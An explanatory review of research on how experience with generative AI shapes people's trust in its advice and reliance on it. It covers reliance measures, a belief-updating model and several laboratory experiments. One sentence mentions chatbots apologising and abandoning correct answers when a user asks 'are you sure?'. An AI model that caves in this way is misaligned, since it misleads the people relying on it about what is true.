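# How Experience with Generative AI Affects Trust in Its Recommendations and Reliance on Them

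## What trust, reliance and experience mean, and how they are measured

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or code in reply to a request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from 2025 showing that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week and that most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance. Much of that guidance is good, but some is wrong, and the wrong answers read much like the right ones. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people decide which to follow. They do not yet know whether experience helps. People who have used generative AI for longer, use it more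 often or know more about how it works may be better at judging which recommendations to accept, or they may just accept them more readily.

Suppose a student with 900 euros asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, and it recommends one model. Trust is how strongly the student expects the chatbot to give a good answer. Reliance is what the student does with the advice, whether that is buying the laptop, buying a version with more memory, or ignoring the recommendation. Over-reliance is buying the laptop when it is a poor choice, and under-reliance is turning it down when it is the best choice for the money. Trust calibration is how closely the student's expectation matches the system's actual reliability, either overall or from one answer to the next. A student who expects the chatbot to be right about laptops nine times in ten, when it is right six times in ten, has poorly calibrated trust even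 if this purchase turns out well.

A shopping site would have given the student a ranked list of twenty laptops to choose from, with prices and star ratings. The chatbot gives one fluent recommendation and also justifies it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that structured answers and a confident tone lead people to mistake polish for reliability. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu attribute part of the problem to the effort of checking a long answer. People often take its fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead. Asking "are you sure?" is a poor test, because a chatbot may apologise and abandon a correct answer. The answer may also be right about the laptop's memory but wrong about its battery, which a simple choice between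 accepting and rejecting it does not capture.

People do not necessarily say they trust generative systems more than systems that make recommendations. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) asked 280 Italians to imagine AI systems that either generated content or made recommendations in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. They expected the generative systems to be trusted more, but participants gave the recommenders higher trust ratings on average, with no difference in medicine. Participants rated descriptions and never had to act on an answer, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

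### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how trust and reliance are related, developed with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The paper's examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

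Reliance often depends on circumstances as well as trust, which is why Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The student may fully believe the advice about the laptop but be unable to afford it, or may doubt the advice and follow it anyway because the sale ends at midnight.

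Calibration in their account means that trust matches what the system can do. More trust than that is overtrust, and less is distrust. They add two refinements that matter for experienced users, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or moments. A person can trust a chatbot roughly the right amount overall but too much on battery life and too little on prices.

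This kind of specificity also appears in everyday use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open questions about false but plausible answers from chatbots. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchasing decisions. This trust is differentiated by the stakes of the question. Its calibration, in Lee and See's sense, depends on whether ChatGPT is in fact more accurate about purchases.

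Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine: its past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had for it. People can learn about performance by using a system for a year, provided they find out which answers were wrong, and about process by studying how language models work. A person can have a lot of one kind of experience and little of the other.

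They also warn against treating a trusting disposition as a weakness. In a 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. This single result comes from an older technology, but it shows why readiness to trust and ability to catch errors need to be measured separately.

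### Measures of trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. The most common one in research on AI has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust ("The system is dependable") and five express distrust ("I am wary of the system"). Its designers created it for automation in 2000 and treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with 1,485 people who watched and rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score fitted the answers poorly, but separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A person can find a chatbot dependable and still be wary of it. Many studies instead use one question or a home-made scale, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other studies.

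A more awkward flaw for the study of experience is that one of the questionnaire's seven trust items is "I am familiar with the system" (reprinted in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026)). If someone rates that item 1 in the first week and 7 a year later, and changes no other answer, their average trust score rises by 6/7, or about 0.86 of a point. Part of any link between experience and this score therefore comes from the scale itself.

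Trust scores partly predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 (0 is no relation, 1 a perfect one) between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The answers account for about 18% of the variation in following. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of chatbot answers to scholarly questions, measured reliance by how little people edited the generated text. Reliance correlated with trust at 0.57 under an ordinary interface, but not significantly under one that set out claims and their evidence. In an experiment in Bremen, the link between stated trust and behaviour was weak. The strength of the relation evidently changes with the task and the interface, so researchers cannot infer reliance from a trust score alone.

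*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas for two measures of behaviour. The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. Suppose the student and the chatbot compare 100 pairs of laptops and agree from the start on 60. The student then switches to the chatbot's answer on 10 of the other 40. The agreement rate is 70% and the switch rate is 25%. Of the 70 final agreements, 60 were there from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice.

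For numbers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a student guesses that a laptop costs 1,000 euros, a chatbot puts it at 800 and the student settles on 850, the weight of advice is (850 − 1,000) / (800 − 1,000) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person kept the first estimate, and 1 means that the person adopted the AI's. The measure becomes unstable when the AI's estimate is close to the person's first one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) asked people to guess the number of beans in a jar. One participant moved from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3, and such outliers were dropped. The measured rate of reliance also depends on the threshold used. In the same study, people relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement towards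 it counts as reliance, but in only 32.7% if the person had to adopt it almost completely.

A person can score high on all of these measures by following bad advice. To find out whether people follow the right advice, researchers use a two-step workflow, in which people give their own answer before they see the AI's and may then change it. Two rates come out of it:

- the switching rate for right advice: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice;
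- the keeping rate against wrong advice: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

The literature calls these two rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Together they give a measure called discrimination, which is the share of right recommendations a person accepts minus the share of wrong ones they accept. When the person and the AI disagree and only two answers are possible, discrimination equals the sum of the two rates minus one. Someone who switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong scores zero.

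*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, 20 of which used a process of two or more steps. The studies differed in what they counted as over-reliance. When a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, about half of the studies would record over-reliance. The studies that use the two rates above exclude this case because the AI changed nothing. Over-reliance figures from different papers therefore don't always measure the same thing.

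The two-step workflow makes experiments less realistic. Bo and colleagues chose it because paid participants who see the advice at once have little reason to engage with the question, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. But many people who ask a chatbot about laptops do so because they have no first answer. A rate from a two-step experiment describes people who have already committed to an answer, and it may well understate how often undecided people would follow the same advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that in a long conversation the AI's influence is spread over many turns and affects even how the question is framed, so there may be no single moment of acceptance to record. They suggest tracking how much of the AI's text survives into the final version, or whether people reached their goal.

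### Two users and a hundred disagreements

An invented example shows why discrimination and final accuracy should be considered separately. Two users each disagree with an AI 100 times, and each time exactly one of the two answers, the AI's or the user's first answer, is right. User A accepts 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, while User B accepts 60% and 20%. A user's final answer is correct when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, and the table adds these two counts in that order.

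| | AI right 70 times | AI right 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 63 + 6 = 69 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| User B | 42 + 24 = 66 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 70 + 0 = 70 | 50 + 0 = 50 |

B discriminates better in both columns. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice accepted is 40 percentage points for B and 10 for A, however often the AI is right. Yet A gets more correct answers when the AI is right 70 times. If the AI is right *n* times in 100, A ends with 20 + 0.7*n* correct answers and B with 80 − 0.2*n*, so A does better when *n* is above about 67. With the AI right 70 times, a person who accepted everything without reading it would get more correct answers than either of them.

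When an experiment tests experienced users with a very accurate AI, those who readily accept its advice will tend to score well, which can look like skill. The same users might do badly with a less accurate AI without having changed their behavior. As AI systems improve, the accuracy of people's final decisions becomes a weaker measure of whether they can tell good advice from bad.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer, provides a standard way to measure the same contrast. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to advice in *Beyond AI advice*. They compute sensitivity, *d′*, by converting the two acceptance rates into positions on a normal curve and taking the difference. A's *d′* is 0.44 and B's is 1.09. The response bias, *c*, measures general readiness to accept. It is −1.06 for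 A, who leans heavily towards acceptance, and 0.29 for B, who leans slightly against it.

Berger and colleagues re-analysed ten datasets from experiments on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to detecting fake videos. People who disagreed with right advice adopted it 34% of the time, and people with a right answer kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time. Their discrimination was therefore 14 percentage points, close to user A's, but they were more reluctant to accept advice than user B. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, so on these averages people ended up correct in about 52% of them and would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. Several of the advisers were simple predictive models that gave a label or a probability rather than a chatbot's prose, so the figures may not carry over to generative AI.

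*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI output as signal detection and derives how much evidence of an error a person should need before overriding the AI. This threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It should be higher when errors are rarer and lower when an undetected error would do more harm. On this view, over-reliance means requiring too much evidence for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means requiring too little.

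Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address a contradiction in earlier studies. Teams of a person and an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet the same studies attributed most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. To resolve this, Guo, Wu and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate that an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose. They then separate the performance lost by following the AI at the wrong overall rate from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. These losses need different remedies, because telling people how accurate the AI is may correct the overall rate but does little to help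 them spot wrong answers.

This also affects what counts as a mistake. Passi and colleagues relay an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain and follows the AI on one of its rare errors, they have over-relied judged by the outcome, but they made a sensible choice given what anyone could have expected beforehand. Both standards are useful, but in this field over-reliance usually means accepting advice that was wrong, so a rate above zero doesn't prove that people acted foolishly.

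### Kinds of experience

"Experience" has at least as many meanings as "trust". Duration of use is how long a person has been using generative AI, measured in months or number of sessions. Intensity of use is how often they use it, for example how many times a day. Someone who opened an account in 2022 and asks one question a month has a long duration of use but a low intensity.

Neither figure shows what people use the system for, and the variety of tasks probably matters for learning where it fails. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of users were unsure whether they had ever encountered a false answer. Some attributed this to using the chatbot infrequently, and others to using it in ways they thought less prone to error. One participant used it only to shorten or rearrange their own texts. A person could do that daily for three years and learn little about whether to believe its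 advice on which laptop to buy.

Self-rated familiarity is how well a person feels they know a system, and it can grow with use even if they learn nothing about its errors. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. Researchers measure it by self-rating or by a test, and the two methods can rank the same people differently because people can't account for weaknesses they have never heard of when they rate their own knowledge. Attitude to AI is distinct from both familiarity and literacy. In the study by Guidi and colleagues, people with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher trust ratings, while those with higher AI awareness scores gave slightly lower ones. A frequent user may well have both a positive attitude and high awareness, so a study that combined the two as "experience" could find no effect on trust because their opposite effects cancelled out.

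Learned dependency is habitual reliance on generative AI for solving problems, and researchers measure it with a self-report scale. It differs from over-reliance, which concerns a single recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish errors of judgement in particular instances from a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own thinking, and they note that each can occur without the other. For example, one shopper may consult a chatbot before every purchase but check each claim, while another may ask a chatbot only once and buy the wrong laptop on its advice.

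Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject of the recommendation, and it can reveal errors that knowledge of AI alone can't. A computer technician who has never used a chatbot may see at once that the recommended laptop is too slow for video. A machine-learning engineer who knows little about laptops may know that chatbots invent specifications but be unable to tell which one is invented here. People also misjudge how much they know. Passi and colleagues list overestimating one's own performance among the causes of under-reliance, so overconfidence in a subject can lead a person to reject good advice that someone with real knowledge would accept.

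These kinds of experience tend to occur together, so comparing groups of people rarely separates their effects. Lee and See cite a finding from the 1990s that pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. Pilots had used automation for longer, but they also had professional training and years in a culture that takes automation for granted, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Random assignment solves this problem for only some kinds of experience, since experimenters cannot randomly assign people to three years of daily use. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned whether a participant's assistant gave right or wrong advice over five conversations, which tests what people learn from one assistant's record in a single sitting.

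Most studies measure experience with questions that are easy to ask. Bo and colleagues recorded whether participants used chatbots daily, weekly, monthly or rarely, which measures only intensity. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies tested novices, and that researchers mostly capture expertise through fixed self-reports. Surveys have larger and broader samples but usually measure only stated trust. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), use of LLMs was the strongest predictor of trust in their output, ahead of age, and regular users were more trusting on every topic in the survey. Use may have built that trust, or trusting people may have taken up the tools sooner. Respondents had no particular recommendations to judge, right or wrong, so the finding doesn't show whether regular users would have accepted the right ones.

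## How trust changes with use: learning models and repeated-trial experiments

Experiments can test more directly than surveys whether use changes trust, because the researchers provide the experience. Participants start with a system they have never used, work through a series of its answers, and report their trust or show it through their behavior along the way. Any change in trust over the series comes from something that happened during the study, but that could include boredom or practice at the task as well as the AI's performance.

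### Why use can raise trust or lower it

The simplest reason trust changes is that people learn from outcomes. If the student's chatbot recommends a good laptop, then a good printer, then a bad monitor, the student's estimate of its accuracy should rise twice and then fall. Over enough purchases, that estimate should approach the chatbot's real accuracy, provided the student finds out which purchases were bad.

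People may also overreact to the errors they see, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as a sharp fall in trust after a few visible errors, larger than the evidence justifies, which leads people to avoid even algorithms that outperform them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several studies in which people penalised algorithms more heavily than human advisers for errors. On this account, experienced users would trust AI less than newcomers because they have had more time to see it fail.

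Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*). A run of correct answers makes both errors more likely by lowering vigilance. Someone who has checked forty answers and found nothing wrong has a fair reason to check the next one less carefully. This saves time if the AI is as good as it seems, but makes the person less likely to notice if it isn't.

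Finally, people carry judgements from one task to another. A chatbot uses the same window, voice and name whether it is writing a cover letter or recommending a laptop. A student impressed by its letters may expect its laptop advice to be equally good, while one annoyed by them may ignore sound advice.

### A simple updating model

A simple model shows how the same experience can raise or lower trust. It treats a person's starting belief as a record of earlier answers. Suppose a new user behaves as though they had already seen ten recommendations, eight right and two wrong, a belief written as Beta(8,2). The user's expected accuracy is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, and the total of ten measures how firmly they hold that belief. Someone who starts at Beta(80,20) also expects 80% accuracy, but ten new answers will barely change that expectation.

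The user now receives ten recommendations, five of them wrong. If they notice every error, they add five to each count and reach Beta(13,7), which lowers the accuracy they expect from 80% to 65% (13/20). If they notice only one error, they count nine recommendations as right and one as wrong. That gives Beta(17,3) and raises the accuracy they expect to 85%, so they trust the AI more even though half its recommendations were wrong.

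In general, let *a* be the AI's true accuracy and *q* the chance that the user notices an error. The user counts all the right answers as right, along with the wrong answers that slip past:

apparent accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

As answers accumulate, the user's estimate approaches this figure rather than *a*. For the user who notices one error in five, the figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. After 100 recommendations of the same quality, this user's estimate would be about 89%, while that of the user who notices every error would be about 53%. Longer use has moved the less observant user further from the truth and made them more certain of the wrong figure. With these starting beliefs, the estimate stays at 80% if the user notices two errors in five, rises if they notice fewer, and falls if they notice more.

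| True accuracy | Notices every error | Notices half | Notices one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |

The last column gives apparent accuracy for a user who notices one error in five. The best and worst systems in the table differ by 45 percentage points, but to this user they seem only 9 points apart, because any real difference between two systems is multiplied by *q*. This is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. It arises without any bias in the user's reasoning, since they are updating correctly on a record that is missing most of the errors.

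The model can represent algorithm aversion and automation bias as changes in how users count errors. An averse user counts each noticed error more than once. If each counts three times, the estimate of a user who notices all five errors drops to 13/30, or 43%, which is below the AI's true accuracy. The estimate of a user who notices only one drops to 17/22, or 77%, so overreacting to that error partly makes up for missing the other four. With automation bias, *q* falls as the estimate rises. When a judgement carries over from another task, the imagined starting record comes from a different kind of work.

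The chance of noticing an error depends on the task, the person and their effort. An error in code is obvious if the program crashes, but a buyer may never learn that a better laptop cost the same. Domain knowledge and checking a second source both raise *q*. Some users will also mistake right answers for wrong ones, which would lower apparent accuracy, but the formula leaves this out.

Even an accurate estimate can go out of date, because developers keep replacing their models with better ones. A user who starts at Beta(8,2), sees 100 answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, and notices every error will estimate the model's accuracy at about 62%. If a new model is right 90% of the time, the user will need about 200 more answers before their estimate reaches 80%, where a newcomer with the same initial belief starts. Long, careful experience has left this user with too little trust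 in the new model. They could correct for this by giving less weight to old answers, but only if they know that the model has changed and roughly by how much.

The model also has a limit that matters for all the experiments below: with a single estimate, a user can learn how much to trust the AI overall, but not when to trust it. Suppose the student's chatbot is right about memory nine times in ten and about battery life four times in ten, and the student asks about each equally often. A single running tally will settle at 65%, which is correct on average but doesn't help the student decide whether to believe the next answer about a battery. To learn when to trust the chatbot, the student must keep separate tallies, each of which gathers evidence more slowly, and know which one applies to each question.

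### Learning with full feedback

Biswas and colleagues tested how closely people fit this kind of learning model when they can see every error the AI makes. In their experiment, 240 adults in the United States worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant completed ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

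How far each person should revise their belief about the AI depends on how firmly they held it at the start. To measure this, the researchers asked participants what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80 and would move to about 82 after a right answer or 73 after a wrong one has a starting belief that matches a Beta(8,2) prior.

Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the model (52%, or 47 to 49% under looser rules for which answers to include). The person at 80 would drop to about 76 after an error instead of 73. Over ten grammar trials with seven errors, someone who started from Beta(8,2) and followed the model exactly would fall to 55%, while someone who updated about half as much would still be near 67%. The true accuracy is 30%. Some of the shortfall may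 be an artefact, because many people gave inconsistent answers to the "what if" questions. The strictest analysis could therefore use only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials, and noise in the remaining answers would also make updating look slower than it was. But slow updating is consistent with decades of research on how people revise beliefs, and these results show no sign of the general overreaction to errors that algorithm aversion would predict.

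Expectations also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief, but not after accounting for the participant's belief at the end of that previous task. Because the order of tasks was random, this is good evidence that experience in one task changed expectations in another, and not merely that some people are more trusting throughout.

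Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, arguing that the tasks were unrelated and people should have started afresh. That seems too strict. All three tasks came from what looked like the same system, and in real products a model that does well on one kind of question often does well on others, so some carry-over is sensible. It misled participants here because the researchers had set the accuracies independently. Participants also distinguished between the tasks. After accounting for their beliefs at the end of the previous task, they adjusted their expectations upwards by 7 points more for travel and 9 points more for pictures than for grammar.

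When these beliefs were 10 points higher, the odds of handing the question to the AI were roughly 17 to 20% higher. At any given level of belief, people who were more confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions. Each additional point on the AI literacy scale raised the starting estimate by 2.3 points but had no reliable effect on handing questions over.

Participants learned how much to trust the AI and partly adjusted that trust for each task. They could not learn from its record when to trust it within a task, because the researchers placed the errors at random within each block of ten. The conditions were also unusually favourable for learning, since an immediate and authoritative correction followed every answer. The researchers point out that people can often verify AI output in real life, for example by running code or following a citation. But people have to choose to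 do that, whereas participants in this experiment saw the correction automatically.

### Learning with little or no feedback

Participants in the study by Ventura and colleagues were not told the correct diagnoses. The 418 participants, chosen to reflect the United Kingdom's population by age, sex and region, each assessed 15 predictions from an AI system that classifies skin lesions as harmless or as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The system was a conventional image classifier, not a generative model. For each case, participants saw the image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, and those with the best estimates could earn a bonus.

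The researchers had expected trust to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they found no evidence that it did. The model makes this unsurprising, because lay people with no access to the diagnosis have little chance of noticing an error, so *q* was close to zero and there were few outcomes to learn from. Average trust in the predictions fell by about 0.2 points out of 100 per case, but this decline was not statistically significant after accounting for what participants had been told beforehand. The researchers also could not reliably fit their statistical models of calibration over time, so the evidence on it is thin. The study does not support the idea that short exposure improves calibration, but it doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

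The researchers divided the cases into five sets, and which set a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, but only 6% of the variation in trust itself. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality between the sets. A simpler explanation is that calibration here is the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on the cases they saw, so it could differ between sets even if nobody noticed anything. If everyone gave a rating of 70, those who saw a set with 70% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated and those who saw a set with 50% accuracy would be off by 20 points.

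The same study tested whether telling people about an AI's weaknesses beforehand makes them more careful. One group saw no example predictions. A second group saw a confident and an unconfident example, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. The second group trusted the predictions *more*, with an average rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the first group. Whether their ratings were also better calibrated depended on which of six performance measures the researchers used as the standard.

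The result shows that a warning about an AI's weakness, given alongside examples, cannot be relied on to lower trust. It does not establish that admitting weaknesses makes an AI seem honest and so more trustworthy, because the two groups also saw different examples. A third group saw both kinds of example without the warning, and its trust did not differ significantly from that of the warned group. The extra trust may therefore have come from getting more information of any kind.

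If people can't learn from outcomes, their starting estimate of an adviser's accuracy matters more, and it may be badly wrong. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and they weren't told so, they detected lies less well than on their own. The researchers attribute part of this to what participants expected of AI. Once participants learned how accurate the adviser was, their performance recovered. The accuracy figure gave them information they would otherwise have needed many corrected answers to learn, although it too shows only how much to trust the adviser.

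An AI's manner can also change how much people rely on it without giving them any evidence about its accuracy. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) gave 462 working adults six decisions, and the AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen. For half of the participants, the AI first acknowledged their reasoning and called their choice understandable. This raised the odds of switching to right advice by 80% and to wrong advice by 51%. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the acknowledgement made people more selective about which advice they followed.

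*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, a 2022 conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in South Korea in which participants received partial feedback. Business students rated the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a 20-point scale, in three sessions of ten companies spread over about two months. For each company, they made an estimate, saw the AI's, and decided whether to revise their own. The AI was more accurate than the students. At the end of each session they learned their overall performance, but not how they had done on any particular company. In one experiment 122 students worked from company data alone, and in another 135 students also saw each company's credit score from the previous year.

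Students changed their estimates in about a third of cases after seeing the AI's. They were more likely to change an estimate when it was far from the AI's, but they then moved a smaller share of the way towards it. Among students working from company data alone, first estimates moved towards the AI's by about 0.04 points per company, or roughly a third of a point over a session. Among those who could see last year's score, the gap between their first estimates and the AI's widened by about 0.08 points per company. These figures describe change within sessions, because the analysis accounted separately for any jump between sessions, when students received the feedback.

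*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the full version of this research, covers six studies and reports that participants' first estimates became more similar to the AI's over time. According to *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, accuracy and dependence on the AI's advice both rose steadily from session to session. Most participants still settled between their own estimate and the AI's, and they never deferred to it completely.

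Without separate figures for good and bad advice, the rise in accuracy cannot show that participants learned when to trust the AI. The AI's estimates were more accurate than the participants' own, so even people who moved towards them indiscriminately, like user A in the earlier example, would have become more accurate.

Convergence between participants' estimates and the AI's may not be mainly about trust. Participants made their first estimate for each company before seeing the AI's advice, so if those estimates drifted towards the AI's, they had probably learned something about credit ratings from how it weighs assets, sales and other data. In the conference experiments, about half the participants used a version of the AI that also learned from their estimates, so some of the convergence may have come from changes in the AI. Either kind of convergence creates a problem for the two-step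 workflow. As people's first estimates and the AI's advice become more alike, they disagree less often, and the procedure records less and less of the AI's influence.

### When the errors come early

If early errors permanently damage trust, the order of an AI's successes and failures matters as much as their number. Rejc (2026) tested this with 18 people at a laboratory in Graz for a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*. Participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay digital text and images on the wearer's view, and operated a juice-mixing machine while an assistant based on a large language model gave them instructions. They could also consult a manual, which was always correct. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. It made no mistakes in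 the other two tasks. Participants did not know about the planted errors until the end.

Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction. All 18 rated their trust on a five-point scale before they began and after each task.

| | Before | After task 1 (3 errors) | After task 2 (no errors) | After task 3 (no errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong step (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
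| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

Trust fell by 0.81 points among those who avoided all the errors and by 0.22 among those who did not. The updating model predicts this pattern if the first group noticed more of the errors. With so few people, however, the difference between the groups' trajectories was not statistically significant.

Trust ratings after the errors fit algorithm aversion better than they fit the model. An assistant that gets 13 of 16 steps right is about 81% accurate, so someone who started at Beta(8,2) and noticed all three errors would hardly change their estimate. After another 34 correct steps in the second and third tasks, their estimate would be about 92%. Ratings on a five-point trust scale aren't estimates of accuracy, and people may have started out expecting near-perfect instructions from a machine with access to the manual. Even so, the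 participants who had avoided the errors ended with almost exactly the same trust as they had after the first task, despite the 34 correct steps.

Rejc also found that people with higher trust followed more of the wrong instructions, and concludes that trust makes people vulnerable to over-reliance. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis uses trust scores from after the first task. It is at least as likely that people who caught the errors trusted the assistant less as a result. Before the task, average trust differed by only 0.16 points between people who went on to follow wrong instructions and those who didn't. Those who followed wrong instructions also completed only 69% of the first task correctly, against 94% for the others. They followed an average of 1.9 wrong instructions each, which directly accounts for about 12 points of the 25-point gap. The rest suggests that they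 were also struggling with the task in other ways, or that one mistake led to another.

Rejc compared these participants with 18 others who had done the same tasks some months earlier with an accurate assistant. Average trust started at 3.08 in the group with the faulty assistant and 3.48 in the group with the accurate one. After the first task, it was 2.63 and 3.51, a large difference, but nearly half of that gap was there before anyone saw an error.

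The headsets recorded where people looked, which gives some direct evidence on vigilance. Participants with higher trust spent more time looking at the assistant's messages and less at the manual, as automation bias would predict. But time spent looking at the manual did not predict how many wrong instructions a person followed, so people could evidently look at the correct answer without checking the assistant's instructions against it.

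The seven people who followed no wrong steps did tell good advice from bad in the first task, but they seem to have come away with a general loss of trust that lasted through the next two tasks. Those tasks contained no wrong advice, so it is unclear whether lower trust would have helped them catch more errors or only slowed them down. The headset may also have influenced the results. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of what chatbots tell them, but they were not similarly sceptical of instructions displayed in augmented reality, which felt to them like part of the physical task.

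### From an hour in the laboratory to months of use

Short experiments are good at isolating causes. By fixing the AI's accuracy and randomizing the order of tasks, researchers can establish that people carry expectations from one task to another and estimate how fast they update those expectations. No survey of long-term users could do this. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, note that most earlier studies of whether people use algorithms measured people only once, so even a few sessions are an advance.

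Repeated-trial experiments are much less informative about where trust ends up after months of use, mainly because good AI systems rarely make mistakes. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a session of 30 answers has a 21% chance of containing no errors. A user who notices one error in five has a 74% chance of noticing none. Researchers work around this by making the AI less accurate than most people would tolerate, as with the 30% accuracy on grammar. Participants then see more errors in an hour than they might in weeks of ordinary use, and their attention is still fresh. Vigilance is likely to fade after a long run of correct answers, but these experiments don't include such runs.

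Participants in a laboratory also have to do the tasks they are given. At home, a student who gets bad advice on laptops may keep using the chatbot for cover letters but never ask it about laptops again. Their experience then comes increasingly from tasks the chatbot does well, so their overall trust can rise even though the chatbot has not improved. If it later becomes good at recommending laptops, they won't find out. This selection could produce users who know quite well when to trust AI or users who have stopped testing it, and an experiment with assigned tasks cannot distinguish the two.

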